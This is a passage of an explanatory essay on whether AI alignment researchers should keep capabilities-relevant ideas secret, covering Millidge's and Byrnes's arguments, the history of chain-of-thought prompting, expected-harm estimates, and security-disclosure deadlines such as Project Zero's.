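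Leaders can then defend their decisions with reasons they say they can't reveal, which makes the decisions very hard to question. Two anonymous critics had raised a similar worry about Conjecture's chief executive two months earlier. Secrecy has drawn complaints in biosecurity too. In a forum discussion, someone recalled a professor, broadly sympathetic to the field's aims, who couldn't understand how people expected to solve a problem if they couldn't discuss its nature.

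Finally, Millidge warns that managers could abuse secrecy in bad faith. They could use it to keep employees from comparing notes and noticing a pattern of misconduct, demand obedience by hinting at a good but secret reason, or threaten to dismiss a whistleblower for leaking. Millidge lists this abuse among the failure modes he has observed, but he describes no particular case. It could have happened under Conjecture's policy. The chief executive normally judged leaks, so an employee who took a complaint about a secret project to an outsider would have depended on his verdict to keep their job.

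An organisation could reduce this risk without publishing anything, for example by letting staff complain to an independent person who has access to every project. It is harder to write a rule that stops people from admiring colleagues who know secrets.

### Four conditions for secrecy

Millidge wants people to call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets all four of these conditions:

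1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. It isn't already reasonably well known among machine-learning researchers.
4. There is no reason to expect it to affect safety and capabilities differently. He explains this as an idea that is purely about capabilities, with no implications for safety.

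Millidge's fourth condition is the most permissive, because under it even a small benefit to safety rules out secrecy, however large the benefit to capabilities. The imaginary researcher's way of ordering training texts, which made models both easier to interpret and cheaper to train, might meet the first three conditions. But she couldn't call it an infohazard, because it helps interpretability, even though her reviewer's estimates implied that publishing it in full would do ten times as much harm as good.

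The wording is also unclear. An idea that helps safety and capabilities equally has no differential effect, but it isn't purely about capabilities either.

Byrnes had few complaints about the conditions as a rough guide, and he thought they would have improved matters where Millidge worked. But he objected to using them as a general rule, and thought they addressed the wrong decision. He would ask exactly what to say, to whom and in what context, rather than whether to call an idea infohazardous.

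For example, suppose that transformative AI requires a new paradigm. Byrnes thinks someone has probably already proposed it, but most researchers ignore it because it sounds implausible or nobody has made it work. If a stranger on the internet names the right paradigm, nothing happens, because strangers make such claims all the time. The same claim might have an effect if it came from a keynote speaker at NeurIPS, an unusually persuasive writer, someone who controls research funding, or a programmer who releases code that others can run immediately.

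This is a good objection to the third condition, since an idea that specialists have seen and dismissed can still become dangerous when a respected person endorses it. Conjecture covered this case in its policy by telling staff not to reveal which published training methods the company used. But Byrnes's point also supports Millidge's complaint about overuse, because most people who worry about their ideas are not keynote speakers and can usually speak more freely than a famous researcher.

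Byrnes also rejected the second condition, that the idea must already work at scale. He compared today's AI systems to aeroplanes and transformative AI to a rocket that nobody has built. Early rockets would fly worse than aeroplanes, or not at all, because they need things, such as rocket fuel, that don't exist yet. Inventing rocket fuel would be important progress, but it wouldn't make an aeroplane faster. He thinks the most infohazardous AI work is done by theoretical neuroscientists who build unimpressive models in obscurity, because a full understanding of the human brain would be a recipe for transformative AI, and each part of that understanding is a step towards it, even if it does nothing useful alone.

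If Byrnes is right, the second condition would allow some of the most dangerous ideas to be published. But without that condition, it is very hard to show that anyone is wrong. A researcher with a useless theory of the brain can also say that its importance will only appear once the other pieces exist. Millidge's incentive argument should therefore make people most suspicious of claims about future paradigms, and Byrnes's objection doesn't provide another way to check them.

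Demanding evidence first also has a more practical difficulty, because tests at scale are expensive and someone has to decide how to treat the idea until the results arrive. Read literally, the conditions don't allow anyone to call an untested idea infohazardous. If its author therefore publishes it and it turns out to work, the mistake can't be undone. A temporary label would avoid this. The author could keep the idea private for, say, three months, test it or find someone who can, and publish it if the evidence falls short.

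Byrnes would replace the fourth condition with his own test of whether capabilities researchers will publish the idea anyway before transformative AI arrives. Sudhir argues in *Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir's Shortform* that they usually will, because if one capabilities advance doesn't happen, a similar one does, whereas safety advances are less likely to have a substitute. If that is generally true, most secrecy about capabilities achieves little. But the argument doesn't help identify the exceptions, which are the cases that infohazard policies exist for.

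Another LessWrong commenter proposed that researchers with an exciting but untested idea ask whether hiding it would delay capabilities more than the secrecy procedures would delay alignment. For example, suppose the procedures take up 10% of a year's work from a team of six, in a field of 300 alignment researchers. The whole field loses about 0.7 days of progress. Suppose also that the idea would speed up capabilities by a month if it is both new and effective. If there is a 5% chance of that, secrecy delays capabilities by 1.5 days on average and is worthwhile, but at 1% the delay is only 0.3 days and secrecy isn't worthwhile. The answer depends on the chance that the idea is any good, which Millidge thinks people in this position overestimate.

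Millidge and Byrnes may also have been describing different work environments. Byrnes noted that his experience was quite unlike Millidge's, since he understood that Conjecture wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some aspects of AI capabilities, while his own research mostly didn't require that. Leahy and colleagues wrote in Conjecture's policy that some employees were certain to work on infohazardous projects. Secrecy was therefore a routine part of working there, which created more opportunity for it to become tied to status and rank.

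### Many contributors or a few founders

Millidge also thinks strong secrecy rests on a mistaken "great man" theory of progress, in which one genius solves alignment and everyone else hardly matters. He accepts that a few scientists have far more impact than most, and that the theory at least encourages ambition and independent thinking. But he argues that one person very rarely solves a whole field. He expects alignment to require a deep understanding of neural networks, a lot of software for testing and monitoring AI systems, and regulation agreed between countries.

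Millidge therefore considers a trusted circle a poor substitute for open publication, since most of the people who will contribute are not in it yet. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk, and could not have made his discoveries if physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few elite universities. Most of the people behind current machine learning entered the field after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, set off the deep learning boom. If the experts of 2012 had kept later advances to themselves, Millidge writes, progress would have been immeasurably slower. He also expects the members of a trusted circle to be overwhelmed by requests for review.

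The AlexNet example also helps his opponents, because they want machine learning to progress more slowly. Millidge answers that alignment researchers can't cause this slowdown, because capabilities researchers already share their work freely, get clearer results from their experiments and have better mentors. If alignment researchers stop sharing, they mainly slow down their own field.

Thane Ruthenis, who had proposed a rule about exfohazards, replied on LessWrong that the argument should be about ideas, not people. He thinks a scientific field grows out of a few compact founding ideas, such as general relativity, or the use of gradient descent to train very deep networks. Finding such an idea is hard, but a small group with unusual intuitions can do it. Working out its consequences takes far more labour, but it is relatively straightforward and many people can do it in parallel. On this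 view, an exfohazard is a compact idea that is hard to discover but lets others make large gains through "grunt work". Ruthenis added that most people who worry about exfohazards don't think of themselves as geniuses, but as ordinary researchers who might stumble on something important.

The user who had shared the essay on LessWrong answered that application matters at least as much as theory. Steelmakers succeeded long before anyone could explain their methods, and deep learning advanced mostly through more data and computing power, with little theory. Ruthenis replied that nobody can apply a theory that doesn't exist yet. Both used deep learning as an example. If its progress came mainly from computing power, few ideas are worth hiding, but if it came from one insight about training, hiding that insight early might have mattered a lot.

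Another commenter argued that secrecy doesn't depend on the great-man theory. If progress takes thousands of people, a small group can't do much with a dangerous idea, so the idea is safer with them than in public. That is a fair answer, but by the same reasoning the small group can't do much with an alignment idea either.

### Would someone else have founded information theory?

One commenter thought Einstein was the wrong example, and that Claude Shannon's information theory really was mostly one person's work. If fields differ in this way, people have to work out which kind of field alignment is.

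Before Shannon, engineers generally assumed that each kind of signal needed its own kind of line. He showed in the 1940s that one measure works for all of them. Every message source has an entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe its output, and every line has a capacity in bits. If the entropy is below the capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired, and for long messages the code wastes almost none of the line's capacity.

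For example, a line that randomly flips 11% of the bits has a capacity of

1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5

bits for each bit sent. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, about 3.4% of the message is still wrong, and the message has taken up three times the space. More repetition reduces the errors but uses up still more of the line. Shannon proved that better codes can remove almost all the errors while only doubling the length.

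The commenter's main evidence was that nobody else seems to have been close to Shannon's theory. At Bell Labs, where Shannon worked, the inventors of the transistor worried that a university group would beat them to the patent, but there is no similar trace of a rival to Shannon. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a LessWrong question thread, puts his theory first in a list of discoveries that nobody else was near, and dates the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist, to 20 years before. Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient error-correcting code a few years after Shannon's theory, shared an office with him.

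A sceptic suggested that the problem was new. Anyone who receives "SLRINGTIME" in a telegram can guess the right word, but one wrong letter can turn an encrypted message into nonsense. Shannon worked on cryptography in the 1940s and was among the first people to use computers, so he may simply have encountered the problem early. The sceptic mainly doubted that the theory had made practical uses of computers possible much sooner, and had no strong view about its intellectual importance.

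Another participant, who had worked on such codes, thought engineers would soon have managed without the theory. Hamming's code encodes four bits of data in seven and can correct one error. A cruder scheme sends the four bits twice, each time with a check bit, for a total of ten bits. Hamming's code is 30% shorter, which matters little when the price of electronics halves every few years.

Shannon's defender answered that people had needed better codes long before computers. Operators of the early transatlantic telegraph often had to send a message several times, so five minutes of coding by hand would have been worthwhile, but nobody had devised an efficient code.

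A reply in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* argues that the absence of rivals is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who were close may have dropped their work once they saw the answer. It suggests that other scientists accepted Shannon's and Einstein's work quickly because their fields were ready for it. The sociologist Robert Merton went further. According to John Hedley Brooke, Merton held that simultaneous discovery is the rule, and that most apparent exceptions occur because one scientist got there first and the others stopped.

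The 20 years between Nyquist's work and Shannon's are harder to explain away, so Shannon probably did bring the theory forward by some years. He is then at least one founder whom nobody was about to overtake. But people chose him as an example because he is an extreme case, so his example can't show how common such founders are.

The defender and another commenter thought the two Bell Labs inventions differed because several groups could see the problem that the transistor solved, while hardly anyone had noticed the one that information theory solved. Alignment partly resembles both, since many people work on it and agree that it matters but disagree about exactly what they need to solve.

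Knowing how alignment research advances would settle only how much harm secrecy does, because its benefits depend on how capabilities research advances.

| | Alignment needs many contributors | Alignment needs a few founding ideas |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities advance through many contributors** | Secrecy costs a lot and delays little | Secrecy delays little, and costs a lot if the founders are outside the trusted circle |
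| **Capabilities advance through a few founding ideas** | Secrecy costs a lot but may delay a lot | Secrecy may delay a lot, and costs little if the founders are inside the circle |

Secrecy looks best in the bottom-right case, but even there someone has to choose who is in the circle before the founders have made their discoveries. Einstein would probably not have been invited when he was a patent clerk, so his example supports Millidge's argument even if the great-man theory is true.

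### One engineering project

Tamsin Leake disagreed with the comparison to a scientific field. In her view, researchers in a field try to learn everything about their subject, while solving alignment is more like a single engineering project, which needs only the facts useful to it. Small groups do complete large projects, such as compilers and game engines. Leake also thought the work had to be at least partly private, because some important insights about alignment would also help capabilities. She argued that the people trying to save the world need to finish first, so openness that would let them succeed eventually doesn't help if they finish too late.

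This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only a large open community can solve alignment. But a compiler's developers can run it to see whether it works, and they can draw on decades of published computer science. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of success, and nobody knows which facts the project will need. The comparison fits better once someone has a workable plan. It also covers only the technical part of Millidge's list, since a small private team can't create international regulation.

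One commenter suggested that people who see alignment as a project could call their exfohazards "trade secrets". Governments, subcontractors and ordinary software engineers already understand why a project has those, even if they find talk of dangerous ideas absurd. When someone objected that this was manipulative, others replied that it explains the situation accurately in terms the listener knows.

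The new name would also reduce the status problem, because a trade secret only has to be useful to a business, and having one doesn't make someone sound like a potential saviour of the world. But a company that uses its secret method finds out whether it works, since a useless method won't save it any money. Alignment researchers who hide a capabilities insight usually don't intend to use it, so, much like the socialists at Millidge's party, they would have the secrecy of a business without the test that comes from selling something.

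### Objections without an answer

The LessWrong discussion concentrated on the history of science, because the user who shared the essay had presented that as its main point. One reader almost didn't open the essay for this reason, but then found the other parts much more convincing. Nobody directly answered the claim that people gain status from secret ideas and lose nothing when they are wrong, and nobody from an organisation with an infohazard policy described a better experience.

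Millidge doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes either. His conditions still offer no way to handle an idea that would matter only in a future paradigm, and Byrnes has no way to tell such an idea from a worthless one. Researchers could make overclaiming slightly riskier by leaving a sealed, dated description of the idea with a colleague, who would open it after five years or when someone else published the idea. By then others would know more about whether the idea was important, though the researcher would already have had five years of credit for it.

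## Chain-of-thought prompting and how often a withheld idea is new or useful

A LessWrong reader of Beren Millidge's essay asked for examples of secret ideas that were by now widely known or clearly harmless. Only one person gave an example. He said he wasn't "on the inside" but had gathered that some people at Conjecture came up with chain-of-thought prompting (having a model reason in writing before it answers) and judged it an infohazard shortly before papers describing it were published. He added that the idea works well but was obvious to any schoolteacher.

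### Who kept it secret

Connor Leahy has told this story first-hand, but about EleutherAI, the open research group he belonged to before Conjecture. In a 2022 interview he said that EleutherAI discovered at least two capabilities advances "ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which the group later published. He didn't name the other. He believed he had shown a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who might be able to confirm it.

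The commenter was probably right about the secret but wrong about the organisation. That mistake would be easy to make, since many of Conjecture's first staff came from EleutherAI. Leahy says his plans for a company only became concrete in September or October 2021, a few months before Google published the idea.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper, made the technique famous. At the time, people usually got a language model to do a new task by putting a few solved examples before the question. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the reasoning steps to each example. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that had seen an example with only a question and its answer replied that 27 were left. When the example included the steps, the model subtracted 20, added 6 and got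 9.

With eight worked examples, Google's largest model, PaLM, more than doubled its score on a standard set of school maths problems. It also beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for such problems and a second model to check its answers. But the technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than they did without it.

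Players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used GPT-3, were using chain-of-thought prompting before EleutherAI or Google. They got GPT-3 to do arithmetic by having a fictional character talk through the problem. The pseudonymous writer Gwern keeps a reading list on the subject, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, whose early entries include the players' screenshots from the forum 4chan in 2020. The list also has two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a player called kleptid. A newer copy adds a 2026 article by Reisner, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

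Researchers noticed the technique fairly soon. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described prompts that make a model break a problem into parts before giving a verdict. They credited kleptid's experiments, whose results on maths problems they thought were impressive, and a blog post by Zachary Robertson about guiding GPT-3 through a problem in steps. EleutherAI published some of its own step-by-step experiments on its blog, apparently in late 2021.

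| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players are posting step-by-step arithmetic in public |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell publish their paper |
| September or October 2021 | Leahy's plans for a company become concrete |
| Late 2021 (probably) | EleutherAI publishes its experiments |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish theirs |
| April 2022 | Conjecture announces itself |
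| July 2022 | Conjecture publishes its infohazard policy |

EleutherAI only formed in July 2020, so it would have needed to find the idea almost immediately to be ahead of everyone else. Leahy may have meant that it was ahead of every other research group, a more plausible claim. He may also not have known about the players.

### How good the idea looked at the time

EleutherAI's experiments show how hard it was to judge the idea's value. The group presented them as a test of factored cognition, an alignment research proposal in which a system divides a hard task into pieces it can manage one at a time. In the first test, which used sums with nested brackets, the group gave GPT-3 ten examples that showed either every intermediate step or only the answer.

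| Depth of nesting | Correct with steps (%) | Correct with answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 |

To test whether the longer text helped merely by giving the model more computation, the researchers also padded the answer-only version with spaces to the same length, and it did slightly worse. Wei and colleagues later ran a similar check with a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and that didn't help either.

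EleutherAI then tried harder problems from MathQA, a multiple-choice set of maths word problems. Random guessing would get 20% right, and GPT-3 got between 20.8% and 22.5%, whether or not the examples included the reasoning. A reviewer who saw these results in confidence could reasonably have called the idea a trick that works for sums but fails on realistic problems, and told EleutherAI to publish.

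That would have badly underrated chain-of-thought prompting. MathQA takes some of its problems from an older set called AQuA. On AQuA, PaLM, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, came within two percentage points of the best result when given chain-of-thought prompts. A researcher who had run similar experiments explained in a LessWrong comment why a somewhat better model can make such a difference. If a model has to get 100 tokens right in a row and gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds only 0.003% of the time. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. A prompt that is useless with one model can therefore be very valuable with its successor.

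### What secrecy could have changed

Eighteen months passed between kleptid's tweets and Google's paper, so a more prominent announcement could have made the technique standard at most roughly eighteen months sooner, and probably much less. The idea was public for all of that time, and the large AI companies didn't rush to use it. They lacked a convincing test on large models across many tasks. EleutherAI could have announced the idea with more authority than anonymous gamers, but its results on word problems would have discouraged people.

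Others were also close to discovering chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers had trained models to write out solution steps as early as 2017, and Gwern's directory lists several papers from 2021 on related methods, including one that gave models a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. Many ways to get more out of GPT-3 were still undiscovered, and anyone with access could stumble on one. For example, Reynolds and McDonell gave a mid-sized version of GPT-3 only a French sentence and the names of the two languages. It scored 33.3 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 18.7 for OpenAI's own prompt without examples.

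Secrecy also had drawbacks for safety. Wei and colleagues pointed out that written reasoning partly shows how a model may have reached an answer and can help people find where it went wrong. People who test models for dangerous abilities also need to know such techniques. Matuschak's *Chain-of-thought reasoning* treats the case as a warning about this. In the 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and Google's, people underestimated a model that was already in public use. Matuschak thinks it may be impossible to reliably measure a model's abilities before its release. If the people who find better prompts keep quiet, testers will underestimate models for longer.

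Still, EleutherAI was right that the idea mattered. AI companies now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Gwern's list of papers on the idea has hundreds of entries. If the group made a mistake, it was about novelty, since other people had already found the same idea. This complicates the arguments both for and against secrecy.

### How often a secret idea is new

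Millidge thinks most secret ideas are much less impressive. He says people have often told him about "super infohazardous" ideas, and when he finally heard the details, the idea had been in the machine-learning literature for several years. The evidence that it worked was very mixed, which was why few people used it and its rediscoverer had never heard of it.

Millidge is in a good position to judge because he worked in the field and heard the secrets, but he heard only the ideas that people were willing to tell him. Someone with a new method that really worked might have told fewer people, and even if Millidge had heard about it, he could hardly have described it in an essay. His experience is good evidence that false alarms are common, but much weaker evidence of how often a withheld idea is a real discovery.

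He also explains why a literature search can mislead. Academics can rarely publish failed attempts, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea on which several PhD students have already wasted a year, particularly if it is simple and easy to test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one simple idea in ten works, that somebody has already tried 80% of such ideas, and that people publish 90% of their successes but only 5% of their failures. Someone who searches and finds nothing should lower the chance that the idea works from 10% to about 3%. If the idea depends on unusual knowledge, so that there is only a 10% chance that anyone has tried it, the same search lowers the chance only to about 9%. Finding nothing is stronger evidence against a newcomer's obvious idea than against a specialist's unusual one.

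### How often a new idea works

Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers' ideas turn out to be new or to work. The closest substitute is evidence about published ideas, which probably do better than average because their authors have at least tested them.

Even so, many published ideas don't hold up. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, mostly at Google, reimplemented many published changes to the transformer and compared them under the same conditions. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully improve performance, and most of those that did were either small or had been developed in the same code the team used.

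Training methods have a similar record. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. After tuning every method carefully, the team found the best were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. An independent researcher who tests a training trick on a small model could easily overestimate how much it would help a larger one.

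Experts also find it hard to tell from reading which ideas will work. In another 2025 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed 25 specialists in language processing pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better on a benchmark. They were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model the team had trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. The comparison is harder than the one a trusted reviewer usually faces, since both ideas were good enough to appear in a paper. But the result suggests that reviewers shouldn't be very confident about whether an idea will work.

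Ideas from chatbots deserve extra suspicion. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) assigned 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model, and each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers had rated the models' ideas as more novel before the work was done, but afterward the scores of those ideas fell considerably more than those of the human ideas. So many people came to LessWrong with what they believed were discoveries made in conversation with a chatbot that someone wrote a post for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025).

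### Why a few ideas matter so much

The best evidence on the other side is the induction-heads paper, a safety study that helped the designers of H3. Hyena, a 2023 design from an overlapping group, also drew on tests inspired by interpretability research. Its designers reported that it matched a transformer with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. So safety research can produce a new and useful insight without anyone looking for one. But the induction-heads finding came from a leading AI company and was among the most influential in its field, so it does not indicate what a typical forum post contains.

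The history of AI also suggests that a few ideas account for most of the progress. By one estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retested important innovations from that period in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they eventually accounted for came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, so small experiments show much less of it.

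Chain-of-thought prompting did harm in small models and a lot of good in large ones. In this it resembled the transformer and differed from the optimisers, whose advantage shrank in larger models. Somebody with one workstation can't easily tell which kind of idea they have. Most tricks that look good on it will lose their advantage in larger models, and a trick that looks mediocre may be more worrying.

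When Leahy compared Conjecture's secrecy to wearing a seat belt, he was thinking of rare, large gains. He expected the company to publish much of its work, perhaps nearly all of its interpretability research. But he thought someone trying to make a network more interpretable would eventually find a fairly simple change that made it, say, five times more efficient.

### Putting the chances together

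These considerations fit into a simple estimate. The expected harm from posting an idea is

chance it is new × chance it works × chance companies adopt it because of the post × months gained.

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. "New" has to mean new to the people who could use the idea. Chain-of-thought prompting was public in 2020 in a 4chan thread about video games, but someone at Google who hadn't seen the thread could still have learned it from EleutherAI.

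The other side of the comparison is the alignment work lost to secrecy. Both can be measured as time lost by the whole alignment field. If dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, the field loses a month. If secrecy takes a month of work from one average researcher in a field of 300, the field loses a three-hundredth of a month, or about two and a half hours.

These numbers are invented. The newcomer loses two months to secrecy because they can't get feedback, but their work counts for only a tenth of an average researcher's. The expert loses half a month, and their work counts for three times the average.

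| | Newcomer | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the idea is new | 5% | 50% |
| Chance it works in large models | 3% | 20% |
| Chance companies adopt it because of the post | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of all three | 0.003% | 3% |
| Expected harm if adoption always gains 3 days | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Expected harm if 1 adopted idea in 20 gains a year | 55 seconds | 15 hours |
| Alignment work lost through secrecy | 29 minutes | 3.7 hours |

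The newcomer should post the idea. Secrecy would be worthwhile only if an adopted idea sped up AI companies by an average of about 22 months. The large number of newcomers doesn't change this. Andrew Critch is right to warn that small risks accumulate, but small losses of research accumulate too. If 10,000 newcomers posted, the expected harm would total about six days, whereas if all 10,000 stayed silent, almost seven months of alignment work would be lost.

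Whether the expert should publish depends on the rare idea that gains much more time than usual. If every adopted idea gains three days, secrecy does more harm than it prevents, and the expert should publish. If one in 20 gains a whole year and the rest still gain three days, the expected harm is about seven times as large, and the expert should keep quiet. The ideas that gain a year account for 86% of that expected harm.

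The estimate is fragile, though. If the expert is overconfident and each of the three chances is really a third as large, the expected harm falls by a factor of 27, to about half an hour, and publishing is again the better choice. Millidge's argument that people gain status from having dangerous ideas is a reason to expect this kind of overestimate. An expert might also leave out the benefit of the idea itself. Keeping chain-of-thought prompting secret would have deprived alignment researchers of a useful way to inspect models. A loss like that belongs in the last row of the table, and it could easily be larger than the expert's half-month of extra trouble.

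In practice, the estimate is more useful for showing which input someone should check first. For a newcomer, that is novelty, because a search takes an afternoon and usually answers the question. An expert benefits more from thinking about the last two terms, which are who would read the post and how large the gain could be at most.

### When AI systems do the research

Automated research inside AI companies changes several of these inputs. Gwern's newer directory lists a 2026 account by Nicholas Carlini, who set a team of AI agents to write a C compiler, a large, demanding program, and then mostly left them alone. Many machine-learning ideas take less engineering than that to try. A company that can give such work to its own models can try far more ideas than its staff could, including old ones that nobody had time for.

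It is therefore more likely to have found an outsider's idea already. If it hasn't, it will probably find the idea soon, so a post saves it less time. Both changes strengthen the case for publishing the idea.

But a company's models can also test whatever looks promising in public papers and forum posts. Chain-of-thought prompting was public for a year and a half while hardly anyone with a large model tried it properly. An automated researcher might have tested it within a week. If companies do this, a post by an unknown author is much more likely to have an effect than it was in 2020, and the newcomer's 2% may be too low.

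For the expert in the table, suppose the chance that the idea is new falls from 50% to 30%, the chance of adoption doubles to 60%, and the rare large gain shrinks from a year to a month because the company would soon have found the idea itself. The expected harm then drops from 15 hours to 3.8, almost exactly the loss from secrecy. Slightly different guesses could make the expected harm larger or smaller than that loss.

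The same tools let the expert test the idea before deciding. If a good test raises the chance that it works from 20% to 80%, the expected harm goes back up to about 15 hours. If the test fails, there is little reason to withhold the idea. But a convincing test may need a large model, and most independent researchers can't afford to train one. They would have to rely on small experiments. Such experiments made the new optimisers look better than they were, and would have made chain-of-thought prompting look useless.

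## Computer-security disclosure as a model for handling AI ideas

An author who can't judge how dangerous an idea is could report it to someone able to deal with it. People who find software flaws routinely warn whoever maintains the software, allow time for a repair, and then publish the flaw. In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, LessWrong user MadHatter (2023) wanted to treat dangerous ideas in general the same way. Steven Byrnes, who decides case by case which of his own ideas to share, spent much of the comment thread asking what publishing them would achieve.

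MadHatter argued that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it. If a few people know it, it will get out eventually, and until then it mostly gives those few an advantage. MadHatter also thought that nothing could be all that dangerous once everyone knew how it worked, and concluded that anyone who knows an infohazard, and suspects that at least one other person does too, has a duty to broadcast it after "some sort of responsible disclosure process" with their government.

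Byrnes asked how this would work if an expert discovered an easy way to make a deadly new virus with widely available equipment. MadHatter answered that the expert should follow the standard procedure for a security flaw, which meant telling the CDC, the US public health agency, through a secure channel and waiting for permission to publish. The expert could set a limit on the wait. MadHatter didn't know which agency was responsible for AI and guessed the National Security Agency.

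Byrnes then imagined CDC officials replying that they had worked on pandemic defence for decades and wouldn't finish soon. Because the recipe needed only common equipment, they would have nothing specific to regulate, and publishing it would be one of the worst things anyone had ever done. Byrnes wouldn't suspect the CDC of planning to release the virus itself, so he saw no reason ever to publish and set the right time limit at "infinity".

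MadHatter replied that the industry standard was 90 days, and would start from that number if the CDC refused to discuss the matter in good faith. If the CDC did engage, MadHatter would wait as long as it asked, unless it seemed to be stalling to get an unfair advantage. The resulting deadline of "90 days, plus or minus a few decades" is too loose to put pressure on anyone.

When Byrnes asked what harm would come from keeping the recipe secret, MadHatter said they mostly agreed about pandemics and turned to AI. MadHatter worried that only governments and large companies would have strong language models, and would use them to manipulate public opinion. That is an argument for spreading access to AI, and someone could accept it without believing that publishing a dangerous idea makes it safer. MadHatter also predicted that if everyone released what they knew, human-level AI would exist within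 months. For someone who thinks alignment needs more time, that prediction is a strong reason to reject MadHatter's rule.

MadHatter's best argument was that every dangerous process has a slowest step, which governments can control once they know about it. A country that wants to enrich uranium has to buy special equipment, and other countries notice. Another commenter asked what would happen if people could make an enormous bomb from essential household items. For advanced AI, the most obvious step to control is access to computing power. Publishing an idea that makes training cheaper would weaken the protection MadHatter was counting on.

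Martin Randall, who reviewed the post later, thought its reasoning had gaps but offered a better argument for a similar conclusion. He distinguished dangers that someone can mitigate from dangers that nobody can. A person who finds a danger usually can't tell alone which kind it is, so they should ask someone who might know. This is a good reason to make the private report, but it leaves open what the finder should do if nobody can mitigate the danger.

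An earlier discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum had divided along the same line. One participant recommended the security protocol, in which the finder contacts the firm responsible and, if it doesn't reply, publishes the problem or at least hints at it. Another, who worked on biological risks, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that because security researchers try not to publicise a flaw before there is a fix, people who find a biological danger should tell only those best placed to reduce it. This participant added that a biological danger might be much harder to fix than a software flaw.

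### From private report to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. The vendor writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder publishes the technical details once the patch is out or a deadline passes. Sometimes an outside coordinator helps, for example when the vendor doesn't answer. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) contrasted this approach with "full disclosure", in which the finder gives the details to everybody at once.

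The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The delays mattered because attackers regularly find the same flaws. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

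Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a particular flaw. If the vendor takes six months to fix it, attackers have about a 26% chance of finding it first. If a publication deadline gets the vendor to finish in two months, the chance falls to 10%. The threat to publish makes users safer as long as vendors usually act on it.

Vendors usually fix flaws before they become public. By July 2025, only 95 of the 2,131 flaws in Project Zero's count had become public without a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. There was no comparison group, so vendors might have become faster anyway, but Project Zero's researchers had also seen how vendors responded without deadlines.

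Project Zero also argues that publishing the few flaws that remain unfixed does little harm. Each report typically covers one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and anyone skilled enough to do the rest could probably have found another way in. Even so, it extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware vulnerabilities.

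In July 2025 Project Zero added an early public notice, to be published within about a week of a report (Willis, 2025). The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It is meant for companies that build on someone else's software, such as a phone maker that uses a chip maker's drivers. These companies often take a long time to pass a fix on to their customers, and an early warning lets them prepare.

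Google Project Zero changed its disclosure deadline in November 2026. Under the older rule, set out in its *90+30 policy*, a vendor that released a patch within 90 days got another 30 days for users to install it before the team published the details. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes on a fixed day whether or not there is a patch, and it will shorten the deadline in 2027 and again in 2028.

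| Vendor releases a patch | Details public under the 90+30 rule | Since November 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 3 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Not within 120 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Project Zero still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have already published, and flaws whose vendors ask it to publish. Hardware flaws may also get extra time.

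### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

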